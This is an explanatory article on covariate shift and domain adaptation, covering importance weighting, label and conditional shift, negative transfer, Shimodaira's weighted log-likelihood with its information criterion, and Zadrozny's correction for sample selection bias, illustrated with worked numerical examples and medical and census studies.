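# Covariate shift, domain adaptation and the accuracy cost of aligning distributions

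## What distribution mismatch is and what a correction must assume

Covariate shift occurs when a predictive model's inputs are distributed differently in training and in use, but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. Domain adaptation is the part of statistics and machine learning that tries to make a model trained on data from one domain work in another. A domain is a probability distribution over pairs of an input x, such as a patient's measurements, and a label y, such as whether the patient has a disease. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is the one in which people will use the model. Most adaptation methods try to make the two domains resemble each other, but sometimes they succeed at that and still leave the model less accurate on the target than it was before.

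### Why a good test score does not carry over

Developers usually estimate a model's error by holding back a random part of their labelled data and scoring the model on it. The held-back part comes from the same distribution as the rest, so as the sample grows, its average error converges to the expected error in the source domain. More data from that distribution makes the estimate more precise but no more relevant to other domains. Even a second, independently collected dataset can share the first one's biases. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out that difficulty recruiting severely ill patients will probably distort every dataset in the same way.

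The standard case is a model built at one hospital and used at another. In *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, Kouw and Loog (2019) take heart patients from Budapest as the source and heart patients from Long Beach, California, as the target, with age and cholesterol as the inputs. The two groups differ in age, and a straight-line boundary that separates sick from healthy patients in Budapest separates them poorly in Long Beach. Equipment can also cause a mismatch. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner, whose calibration and acquisition settings produce images unlike the ones the system learned from. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, adds referral patterns, laboratory assays and record systems as causes, and treats the resulting loss of performance as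 expected.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning scores that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of them tested the model at a geographically separate hospital. The usual measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who does not (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospitals, and in 49.5% of cases it fell by more than 0.05. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. Some of the average drop may be unrelated to the change of hospital, because where a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one with the best internal score, and that score tends to be an overestimate. Two American databases also supplied data for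 83% of the validated studies. Still, the results vary so widely that nobody can infer a model's performance at a new hospital from its performance at the old one.

### Three ways for two domains to differ

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The left-hand split corresponds to drawing an input and then its label, and the right-hand split to drawing a label and then an input typical of that label. Each split suggests its own simple kind of mismatch, in which one factor changes and the other stays the same.

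Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits the assumption to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 collection by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk attached to any given habit.

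Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still running in January during an outbreak. An infected lung looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but more patients are infected in January. A pure label shift cannot explain the losses that Rockenschaub and colleagues found, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above well ones and does not depend on how many there are of each.

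Under conditional shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, so neither P(y|x) nor P(x|y) carries over. This affects an income predictor when people with the same recorded age and schooling earn more in one region than in another. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which tests 7,650 pairs of source and target regions, argues that such shifts are common in tabular data because important variables are missing. In image recognition, by contrast, people label the same picture consistently wherever it comes from, and the usual problem is a change in P(x). The terminology is not settled. Kouw and Loog use the term "concept shift", while *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, uses "conditional shift" for a change in P(x|y) with the class proportions fixed.

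Covariate shift and label shift are competing assumptions, and choosing one over the other can greatly change the resulting estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the only input is whether a patient coughs, and that 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough. In August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, 10.1% cough, and a coughing patient has a 0.9% chance of pneumonia. In January, 14% of patients cough. Someone who assumes covariate shift keeps the 0.9% and estimates that 0.13% of January's patients have pneumonia. Someone who assumes label shift keeps the 90% and 10% and calculates that 5% of patients must have pneumonia for 14% to cough, which gives a coughing patient a 32% chance of pneumonia. The unlabelled January data fit both assumptions exactly. Lipton and colleagues say that domain adaptation is impossible without assumptions about what the two domains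 share.

Practitioners can choose an assumption mostly from what they know about how the data arose. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the label, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift when the label causes the inputs, as disease causes symptoms. How patients enter a dataset also matters. Dockès and colleagues simulate predicting tumour volume from a scan whose value is the tumour volume plus the dose of a contrast agent plus noise. If researchers discard scans because of how they look, this causes covariate shift. If low-dose patients rarely enter the dataset, P(y|x) changes, because a given scan value in the source tends to come from a higher dose and a smaller tumour. Recording the dose as a second input would turn this back into covariate shift, so whether P(y|x) is stable depends partly on what x contains.

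### The importance-weighting identity

Let h be a fixed predictor and ℓ(h(x), y) its loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction h(x) is when the truth is y. Write p_S and p_T for the source and target densities. The quantity of interest is the expected loss in the target:

E_T[ ℓ(h(x), y) ] = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) p_T(x, y) dx

Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x, y) changes nothing, provided that p_S(x, y) is not zero anywhere that p_T(x, y) is positive:

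= Σ_y ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) { p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y) } p_S(x, y) dx

This is now an average over the source, with each loss multiplied by a ratio:

= E_S[ w(x, y) ℓ(h(x), y) ], where w(x, y) = p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y)

So far the result holds for any kind of shift, and for that reason it is of little use: the ratio involves the target labels, which nobody has. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) makes the same point, that the weights are unidentifiable until one assumes something about the two domains. Covariate shift is one such assumption. Split both densities and the unchanged factor cancels:

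w(x, y) = p_T(x) p_T(y|x) / ( p_S(x) p_S(y|x) ) = p_T(x) / p_S(x) = w(x)

This ratio of input densities is the importance weight, and unlabelled inputs from the two domains are enough to estimate it. Under label shift, P(x|y) cancels instead, leaving a ratio of class proportions, p_T(y) / p_S(y). The argument does not depend on what caused the shift. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) applies it to people who change their features in response to the model that evaluates them.

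Suppose a model's source data are 90% young patients and 10% old ones, while its target data are split evenly between the two. The model errs on 5% of young patients and 30% of old ones.

| | Source share | Target share | Error | Weight | Share × weight × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 90% | 50% | 5% | 0.556 | 2.5% |
| Old | 10% | 50% | 30% | 5 | 15% |

The source error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. The target error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%, more than twice as high, although the model's error on each group is unchanged. Dividing target share by source share gives weights of 0.556 for the young and 5 for the old, and the weighted source error is 2.5% + 15% = 17.5%. Among 1,000 source patients, the model makes 45 mistakes on the young and 30 on the old, which count as 25 and 150 after weighting. Half of the total weight rests on 100 old patients, which makes the estimate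 noisier.

Dividing by p_S requires support overlap, meaning that every input possible in the target must also be possible in the source. If the source had no old patients, the weight for the young would be 0.5 / 1 and the weighted error would be 2.5%, but the true target error would still be 17.5%. No choice of weights can fix this, because the source contains no information about old patients. Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with a heart-failure dataset that includes only men. Source inputs that never occur in the target are harmless in principle, since they get a weight of zero.

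A change in P(y|x) is harder to detect. Suppose the target hospital diagnoses old patients by a different standard, so that the model errs on 50% of them. The true target error is then 27.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 17.5% because the weights depend only on the age mix. Comparing the inputs would reveal a missing age group, but only target labels can expose this failure. The example also assumes that age group is the whole of x. If the target's old patients are older or frailer than the source's, weighting by age group will not correct for that either.

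### Learning without target labels

Unsupervised domain adaptation is the task of learning a predictor for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. "Unsupervised" refers only to the target. The task is common because inputs are easier to get than labels. For example, a hospital with a new scanner has plenty of scans from it long before radiologists have annotated them. Without target labels, developers cannot measure the predictor's error on the target. Kouw and Loog accept that, as a result, every adaptive classifier relies on some condition and fails on some problem.

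The natural baseline for judging adaptation is a source-only model, trained on the labelled source data with no adaptation. Papers that propose new methods, such as *Model Adaptation* (2025), report this baseline beside their own results on benchmarks where the researchers have the target labels. Negative transfer occurs when adaptation leaves target accuracy below this baseline.

That definition of negative transfer is narrower than the original one. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to 2005 experiments in which Rosenstein and colleagues found that learning from a dissimilar task could hurt performance on the task at hand. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) formally defines it as an algorithm having higher target error with the source data than without them. This definition works well when some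 target labels exist. When there are none, as Wang and colleagues note, the algorithm without source data is close to guessing, so almost anything beats it. For unsupervised adaptation, the useful comparison is between the adapted model and the original source model.

Even then, the measured effect of adaptation can depend on whether the comparison uses individual models or their ensemble. *Iterative Collaborative Source-free Adaptation for Unseen Face Forgery Detection* (2026) compares scores before and after adaptation for five detectors of faked faces and for an ensemble of them. On fakes made with Wav2Lip, the ensemble got worse although the detectors' average score rose from 60.25% to 62.17%. One detector improved from 72.88% to 84.10%, but the other four outweighed it in the ensemble.

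Most adaptation methods either reweight the source examples or transform the features. Reweighting changes how much each source example counts in the training loss. Feature transformation changes the inputs themselves, often to give source and target similar distributions at the part of the model that predicts the label, which is called distribution alignment.

Dockès and colleagues tested a simple version of each on real data. They used 29 features to predict whether participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked. One sample of 100,000 people drew 90% from the youngest fifth of participants and 10% from the oldest fifth, and a second sample reversed the proportions. Training on one age mix and testing on the other lowered the scores of both a linear classifier and gradient boosting, a flexible method that adds up many small decision trees. Weighting the training examples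 towards the test population's age mix helped the linear classifier but hurt gradient boosting. Subtracting the part of each feature that age predicts, a crude way of making young and old look alike, hurt both models in every configuration, including those with no shift, because age helps predict smoking.

The gradient boosting result is the more surprising of the two, because reweighting produced negative transfer even though both conditions of the identity hold by construction. Age was among the 29 features, so selection by age depends only on x and leaves P(y|x) intact, and both samples contain people from both age groups. According to Dockès and colleagues, gradient boosting had already learned the right rule for young and old alike, so the weights had no bias to remove and only reduced the effective amount of data. The identity guarantees a correct average for a predictor that is already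 fixed, but whether training with the weights yields a better predictor depends on the model, particularly on whether it is misspecified, meaning too simple to contain the true relation between inputs and labels.

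## Shimodaira's weighted likelihood, 2000

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) gave covariate shift its name. In it, Shimodaira worked out when training with weights gives a better predictor for a statistician who fits a model to labelled source observations but will judge it on the target. The usual method of fitting is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Shimodaira asked whether to weight the observations first, and how strongly.

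### Surveys and experiments

Weighting was already standard in survey research. If a national health survey samples villagers at ten times the rate of city dwellers to include enough of them, an analyst who wants a result for the whole country counts each villager a tenth as much. Survey statisticians use the term pseudo-maximum likelihood for weighting each person's log-likelihood by the inverse of the probability of selecting that person. Kanamori and Shimodaira point out, in a chapter of the 2009 collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, that this weight is the density ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) in the special case where p_T gives every member of the population the same probability.

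In experimental design, the mismatch is sometimes deliberate. Someone who wants the slope of a dose-response line learns most from very low and very high doses, even if most patients will take something in between. Kanamori and Shimodaira turn this idea into a procedure that takes the target distribution as given and searches for the source distribution with the lowest expected target loss. The source distribution it selects usually differs from the target, so an experimenter who could train on data from the target distribution might still do better with data from another.

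In the same collection, Shimodaira regards the information criterion for choosing how strongly to weight, rather than the weighting itself, as the paper's main contribution. Statisticians had long known that the way a sample is drawn changes its distribution. The method is also older than the paper. The *LSIC Home Page* offers a program for weighted least squares with this criterion in a version dated 21 December 1997.

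### The weighted log-likelihood

Let p(y|x, θ) be the model's probability for label y at input x, with adjustable parameters θ. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the θ that maximises the sum of log p(y_i|x_i, θ) over the n source observations. Shimodaira's version puts a weight on each term:

Σ_i w(x_i) log p(y_i | x_i, θ)

The weight depends on the input alone. If the model is a straight line plus Gaussian noise of fixed size, −log p is the squared error up to constants, and maximising the weighted sum is weighted least squares. The yardstick for the result is the expected loss in the target:

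L_T(θ) = E_T[ −log p(y | x, θ) ]

Apart from a constant, this is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of labels and the model's. The divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

### A misspecified model: the density ratio is best

Suppose that no value of θ reproduces the true relation. As the sample grows, the weighted estimate converges to the θ that minimises the expected weighted loss on the source, E_S[ −w(x) log p(y|x, θ) ]. If w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), this loss equals L_T(θ) by the importance-weighting identity, so the estimate converges to the model's best parameters for the target. Other weights generally lead to parameters with a higher target loss. More data shrinks the random error of every estimate towards zero but does not close this gap, so in a large enough sample, weighting by the density ratio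 gives a lower target loss than these other weights.

For example, suppose the true relationship is y = x², x takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, and the model is a straight line.

| x | True y | Source probability | Target probability | Weight | Best line for source | Best line for target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
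| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

The best line for the source has slope 1.63. Its error is large at x = 2, but this adds little to the source average because only 10% of source inputs fall there. In the target, 45% of inputs do, and the line's mean squared error is 0.488. Fitting the same source data with the weights in the table gives a line of slope 2.37, which has a target error of 0.189.

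On the source, the weighted line has an error of 0.488, against 0.189 for the unweighted line. A straight line cannot fit a parabola, so weighting only changes where the fit is poor. An importance-weighted model is therefore tuned to one target, and it will be less accurate on the original population than the model it replaced.

### A correct model: uniform weights are best

Adding a squared term makes the model a + bx + cx². Setting a = b = 0 and c = 1 reproduces the true values exactly at all three inputs, so the fit is the same for any positive weights.

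The general argument takes one step, which Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, credit to Shimodaira. Fix an input x and compare the expected log-likelihood of the true parameters with that of any others. The true parameters come out ahead by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Since this holds at each x separately, it also holds for any average over x, whether the average uses source frequencies, target frequencies or some other positive weights. All of these estimates converge to the truth, provided the source inputs vary enough to determine the parameters. (Nobody can learn a slope from observations at a single x.)

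The remaining error is random, and weighting increases it. Maximum likelihood with uniform weights has the smallest variance of these estimates in large samples, because it makes full use of every label. Suppose the true relationship is a straight line after all, each label carries noise with a standard deviation of 2, and there are 20 source observations: nine at x = 0, nine at x = 1 and two at x = 2. The squared distance between the fitted line and the true one, averaged over the target distribution, is 0.63 with uniform weights and 0.94 with the density ratio. There is no bias to remove in this case, and the full weights give 45% of the total to the two labels at x = 2, so the noise in those two labels largely determines the line. Dockès and colleagues gave the same explanation for why weighting harmed gradient boosting in their smoking experiment.

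Both of Shimodaira's results concern very large samples. Feng and Tian also report a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues that bounds the target loss of unweighted training at a finite sample size.

### Weights raised to a power

Real models are usually somewhat wrong and real samples are limited, so neither extreme need be best. Shimodaira's compromise is to raise the density ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1:

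w(x) = ( p_T(x) / p_S(x) )^λ

At λ = 0 every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary maximum likelihood. At λ = 1 the weights are the full density ratio. Values in between pull extreme weights towards 1. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 100 becomes 10 and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.1.

We again fit a straight line to the parabola, now with the same noise added to the labels. Part of the fitted line's error, the misfit, comes from estimating the wrong line and does not depend on the sample size. The rest comes from the noise. The table gives the average squared distance from the true curve over the target inputs.

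| Power λ | Average slope | Misfit | Noise, 20 labels | Total, 20 labels | Total, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.37 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

With 20 labels, full weighting (λ = 1) is slightly worse than no weighting, and taking the square root of the weights (λ = 0.5) beats both. Compared with full weighting, the square root removes about four fifths of the avoidable misfit and adds only about a third of the extra noise. With 200 labels in the same proportions, the error from noise is a tenth as large and full weighting is best. Full weighting overtakes the square root at about 70 labels. If the noise were halved, it would do so at about 17, so there is no fixed sample size above which weighting by the full density ratio becomes safe.

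### The information criterion

In practice nobody can draw up that table, because it requires the true curve. Shimodaira's criterion estimates the total from the source data and the density ratio:

IC(w) = −2 Σ_i { p_T(x_i) / p_S(x_i) } log p(y_i | x_i, θ̂_w) + 2 tr( K H⁻¹ )

Here θ̂_w is the estimate obtained with the weights w, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the fitted model's loss on the source data, weighted by the full density ratio whatever power λ was used in fitting. It estimates the target loss but tends to be too low, because the model was fitted to the same labels. It falls as λ rises, since the fit at λ = 1 minimises exactly this term.

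The second term corrects the optimism. Let g be the gradient of an observation's loss with respect to θ. K is the source average of w(x) · {p_T(x)/p_S(x)} · g gᵀ, and it becomes large when a few heavily weighted observations dominate. H is the source average of w(x) times the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it measures how sharply the data determine the parameters. Shimodaira proved that IC(w)/2n estimates the expected target loss with a bias that shrinks faster than 1/n. If there is no shift and the model is correct, K equals H, the trace is the number of parameters, and the formula reduces to Akaike's information criterion of 1974, which statisticians use to choose between models of different sizes.

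The statistician computes IC for a range of powers and keeps the power with the lowest IC. If there are several candidate models, the same comparison selects the model and the power together. The formula requires a density ratio that is known or already estimated well, which is a demanding condition.

The 2000 paper tests the method on polynomial regression, in worked examples and simulations. Kanamori and Shimodaira's 2009 chapter gives a similar example. The true function is the cubic y = −x + x³, with added noise of standard deviation 0.3, and the model is again a straight line. The 100 source inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs come from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The shift looks mild, but with unlimited data the best line has a slope of 0.5 for the source and −0.73 for the target.

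Kanamori and Shimodaira fitted a line to the source data, weighted by the full density ratio, and it nearly matched an ordinary line fitted to 100 fresh observations from the target. Weighting worked well here because the cubic is almost straight over the range where most target inputs lie, roughly −0.6 to 0.6, and observations outside that range get almost no weight. The criterion was nonetheless lowest at λ = 0.56, a milder correction than the full ratio. This is one simulated dataset with an exactly known density ratio, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't establish how often the criterion picks a good power.

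### Is misspecification avoidable?

*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) argues that analysts cannot avoid weights simply by using a richer model, even if weights matter only when the model is too simple. A very complex model has a large variance, so analysts still have to find one that is complex enough and no more. That search involves scoring candidates that are too simple, and under covariate shift their scores on held-out source data are misleading. Analysts therefore need weighted cross-validation to choose the model, even if the final model does not need weights.

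Shimodaira's reply, in the 2009 collection, draws on later work on evolutionary trees. Biologists keep elaborating their models of how DNA changes, but the data accumulate faster, so the models remain far from the truth relative to the amount of data. A model that is good enough for a small sample can be badly misspecified for a large one, as in the parabola example, where the line's misfit was the same at 200 labels as at 20 but came to make up most of the error. Shimodaira also points out that many users want a model with a few parameters that they can interpret.

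Arthur Gretton, another contributor to the collection, is more sceptical. In experiments with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, his group found little difference between weighted and unweighted training, and weighting was not always better. Weighting helped more when they chose a simpler model than cross-validation would have picked. Researchers often do this in brain imaging, where linear classifiers are popular because samples are small and the results are easy to read. The two positions are compatible, but Gretton's experience suggests that the case for weighting the training loss is strongest when someone has accepted a simple model for other reasons, and weak when the only aim is accuracy and there are enough data to fit a flexible model.

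### Averaging over powers

The criterion used to choose a single power is an estimate, so in a small sample its minimum can fall at the wrong power. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, instead fit a linear regression for each power in the grid 0, 0.1, …, 1 and average the eleven sets of coefficients, using non-negative proportions that add up to one.

To set the proportions, Zhang and colleagues use the fully weighted fit (λ = 1) as a reference, because it is nearly unbiased for the target, though noisy. They minimise the sum of a distance and a penalty. The distance is the average squared gap, over unlabelled target inputs, between the predictions of the averaged model and those of the reference. Minimising the distance alone would select only the reference. The penalty grows with the amount of label noise that the averaged model shares with the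 reference, so it favours the less noisy fits at low λ. The derivation multiplies the penalty by 2, but they also use log n, which grows slowly with the sample size.

Their theorems extend Shimodaira's two results to the average. If the model is misspecified, the ratio of the method's target error to that of the best possible average of the candidates tends to 1. If the model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample, the proportions concentrate on powers close to 0. The user does not need to know which case applies. The proofs require the estimated density ratio to be accurate and the true ratio to be bounded. The second condition excludes cases such as a Gaussian target that is more spread out than its Gaussian source.

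Zhang and colleagues tested the method on American birth records, with 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. The methods predicted a baby's weight from the mother's age, smoking, prenatal visits and similar variables. Each of 1,000 repetitions used 50 to 200 labelled births from 2016 and 1,000 unlabelled ones from 2024. The table shows how much each method's mean squared error on 2024 births exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition, in hundredths of a squared kilogram. Averaging here uses the log n penalty, and the density ratios are estimates.

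| Labelled births | Average over powers | One power, Shimodaira's criterion | No weighting | Full weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Full weighting did worst at every sample size. Shimodaira's criterion, which could have chosen λ = 0, did worse than unweighted regression until there were 200 births. Averaging did best throughout, but only slightly. At 200 births, its advantage over no weighting was about 0.0004 squared kilograms. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a misspecified linear model and a stronger shift, and their results matched what the parabola example predicts. Unweighted regression was hard to beat when samples were small and labels noisy, but it did worse than the more strongly weighted fits as the noise decreased.

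## Zadrozny's correction for biased samples, 2004

Shimodaira's method starts from two densities, regardless of why they differ. Often they differ because the training examples are a subset of the target population, chosen by some selection process. For instance, a hospital may want to predict a drug's side effects for anyone who might take it, but know them only for patients whose doctors prescribed it. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, derived the weights from the selection process and then examined which common learning methods need them.

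Economists had worked on the same problem for decades, mostly because people choose whether to answer surveys. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1979) treated the bias as if the analyst had left a variable out of the regression. He estimated each person's probability of entering the sample, used it to compute the missing variable, and then ran an ordinary regression with that variable included. He applied the method to women's labour supply. Zadrozny kept the idea of estimating the selection probability but wanted a correction for any classifier, whereas Heckman's procedure only suits linear regression.

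### The selection variable

Zadrozny adds a third variable, s, to each example (x, y). Each triple (x, y, s) comes from a distribution D, and the learner sees the example only if s = 1. The target domain is D with s ignored, and the source domain is D restricted to s = 1. What the learner can do about the bias depends on how s relates to x and y. The table illustrates this with a bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan but has repayment records for only some of them.

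| Selection depends on | How the bank's records might arise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither x nor y | The bank approves applicants by lottery | No bias |
| x alone | A formula approves applicants from their recorded details | Covariate shift |
| y alone | An analyst pulls the files of all defaulters and a tenth of the others | Label shift |
| Both x and y | Loan officers also rely on an unrecorded interview | Conditional shift |

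If selection depends only on the label, the bias is easy to correct once the selection rates are known. Matthias Hein derives a new decision threshold for this case in the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Suppose a study recruits every sick patient and one healthy patient in nine. A classifier trained on it should then call a patient sick only above a predicted probability of 0.9, instead of 0.5. If selection depends on both the features x and the label y, Zadrozny argues that the right rule can't be learned without data on whatever else controlled the selection.

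Zadrozny regards selection on x alone as the most important case for classification, and she argues that practitioners can often achieve it by recording more features. In the drug example, x should include everything the doctors considered when they chose whom to treat, even details with no bearing on side effects. Including such details does no harm when the only goal is accurate prediction, but an economist would leave them out because economists want a formula that reflects how y really depends on x.

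Zadrozny's fallback argument is weaker. She says that even if some influence on selection goes unrecorded, assuming selection on x alone is more realistic than assuming no bias. That may be so, but a more realistic assumption doesn't guarantee a better correction. Hein points to a difficulty with weighting when nobody knows how the selection worked. Suppose the bank approved 80% of applicants with one kind of record and 90% of those repaid. Then at least 72% of all such applicants would have repaid, even if every rejected one had defaulted. If it approved only 10% of applicants with another kind of record, and again 90% repaid, the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Weighting counts each example of the second kind eight times as heavily as each of the first, so it gives the most weight to the least trustworthy labels. Hein left the problem open.

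### The bias correction theorem

Assume that selection depends on x alone, so P(s=1|x,y) = P(s=1|x), and that every x has some chance of selection. For any classifier h and any loss ℓ, Zadrozny's theorem then gives the target loss as a weighted average over the selected examples:

E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ] = E[ w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) | s = 1 ], where w(x) = P(s=1) / P(s=1|x)

To prove it, write out the right-hand side as a sum over the selected examples and apply Bayes' rule to their distribution:

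Σ w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) P(x, y | s=1) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) · { P(s=1) / P(s=1|x) } · { P(s=1|x,y) P(x,y) / P(s=1) }

The two factors P(s=1) cancel, as do P(s=1|x,y) and P(s=1|x), which are equal by assumption. This leaves Σ ℓ(h(x), y) P(x,y), the expected loss in the target.

The weight P(s=1)/P(s=1|x) equals the importance weight p_T(x)/p_S(x), because the source density is p_S(x) = P(x|s=1) = P(s=1|x) p_T(x) / P(s=1). In the earlier example, 90% of source patients and 50% of target patients were young. A study would produce that source if it took every young patient and one in nine old patients from the target population. The overall selection probability would be 0.556, so the weights would be 0.556/1 = 0.556 for the young and 0.556/0.111 = 5 for the old, the same as before.

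Some covariate shifts cannot arise by selection. Since no probability exceeds 1, w(x) is at least P(s=1), so the source density can be at most 1/P(s=1) times the target density. Hein gives the example of two Gaussians with equal spread and different means, whose density ratio grows without limit in one tail. The importance-weighting identity still holds for that shift because it requires only support overlap.

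Zadrozny's form has the practical advantage that an analyst who has a list of the whole population and knows who was selected can estimate P(s=1|x) without labels, by training a classifier to predict s from x. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, add that the analyst needs these probabilities only at the training points. Training does not require the constant P(s=1) either, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change how classifiers rank by weighted loss.

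Zadrozny applies the weights by rejection sampling, which keeps each source example with a probability proportional to its weight. In the patient example, it would keep all 100 old patients and each of the 900 young ones with probability 1/9, leaving about 100 of each. Any learning algorithm can then train on the result as if it came from the target. Sampling with replacement would also produce the right proportions, but it would fill the sample with copies of the same old patients. Rejection sampling discards about 800 of the 1,000 patients, so her recommended version, called costing, repeats the draw and combines the resulting classifiers. Costing comes from her earlier work with two colleagues on cost-sensitive learning, where some mistakes matter more than others. As Cortes and colleagues note, most algorithms accept weights directly and don't need rejection sampling.

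### Local and global learners

Selection on x alone leaves P(y|x) unchanged, so it should not affect a learner that estimates P(y|x) correctly. Zadrozny calls a learner local if, with unlimited data, its output depends only on P(y|x), and global if it also depends on P(x). Selection on x does lasting harm only to global learners. A local learner is less precise in regions where selection left few examples, but this imprecision shrinks as the sample grows.

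Zadrozny classes logistic regression as local because it models the probability of a label directly, as an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the features, and P(y|x, s=1) equals P(y|x). She illustrates this with 1,000 simulated points on a line, labelled at random according to a logistic curve. She then keeps each point with a probability that rises with x. This removes most of the points on the left, but the curve fitted to the rest is the same.

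Naive Bayes is global. It estimates how common each feature value is within each class and multiplies the results, as if the features were independent once the class is known, which they usually are not. Age and marital status are correlated, for example, so oversampling young people lowers the share of married people in each class. In a classifier that modelled the features jointly, this change and the change in age would cancel out, but naive Bayes treats the two as separate evidence.

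Decision trees split the data repeatedly, each time on the single feature that best separates the classes. Zadrozny classifies them as global because the split criterion uses P(y) given one test, such as "income above 40,000", and selection can change that probability even when P(y) given all the features stays the same.

Whether sample selection bias affects a support vector machine depends on the version. The hard-margin version finds the boundary that separates the two classes perfectly with the widest gap. Thinning out the points in some region does not change this boundary in the long run, as long as some remain. The soft-margin version allows points on the wrong side but penalises them, and it minimises the sum of the penalties plus a term that favours a wide gap. Denser regions contribute more penalties, which shifts the boundary towards fitting them, so Zadrozny classes this version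 as global.

Zadrozny tested four learners on the Adult dataset, census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. She made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. For each training size, up to about 20,000, she drew 50 biased and 50 unbiased samples and measured error on the full, unbiased test set.

| Learner | Her classification | Result with biased samples |
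|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Local | Gap to unbiased training shrank as samples grew |
| Naive Bayes | Global | Error rose as samples grew |
| Soft-margin support vector machine | Global | Error fell, but the gap did not shrink |
| C4.5 (a decision tree) | Global | Performed very well |

Zadrozny's tentative explanation for the surprising C4.5 result is that bias affects the choice of splits but not the class estimates in the leaves, the final groups of the tree. That fits this experiment well, because selection depended only on whether a person was under 30. Once a tree splits near that age, everyone in a leaf below the split had almost the same chance of selection, so the class proportions there are right. If a tree never splits on age, its class estimates can still be biased. The experiment is narrower in scope than the theorem, since it measures how much bias harms uncorrected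 learners. Zadrozny did not retrain any of the four learners with the weights, so the experiment provides no evidence that the correction makes a classifier more accurate.

### Evaluation

Zadrozny applied the weights in only one experiment, which estimated an average. The KDD-98 dataset lists people who gave to a charity, with an income level from 0 to 7 and the amount of their last donation. She treated the donation amount as the loss, so estimating its average is the same task as estimating a classifier's average error. The true mean over all donors was 15.62. She then selected donors with probability 0.3 at income levels 0 to 3 and 0.9 at levels 4 to 7, for an overall rate of 0.6. Richer people gave more, so the plain average of the selected donors was consistently too high across 1,000 random selections. Weighting the poorer donors by 0.6/0.3 = 2 and the richer ones by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67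 brought the mean of the 1,000 estimates back to 15.62, with slightly more variance.

This is an easy test, because she knew the exact selection probabilities and the largest weight was only three times the smallest. Estimates can be less accurate under harder conditions. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* cites 2016 experiments in which weighted error estimates were consistently too low. This can happen when a few rare examples have most of the total weight. A typical sample then contains too few of them, and the occasional sample with many gives an estimate that is far too high.

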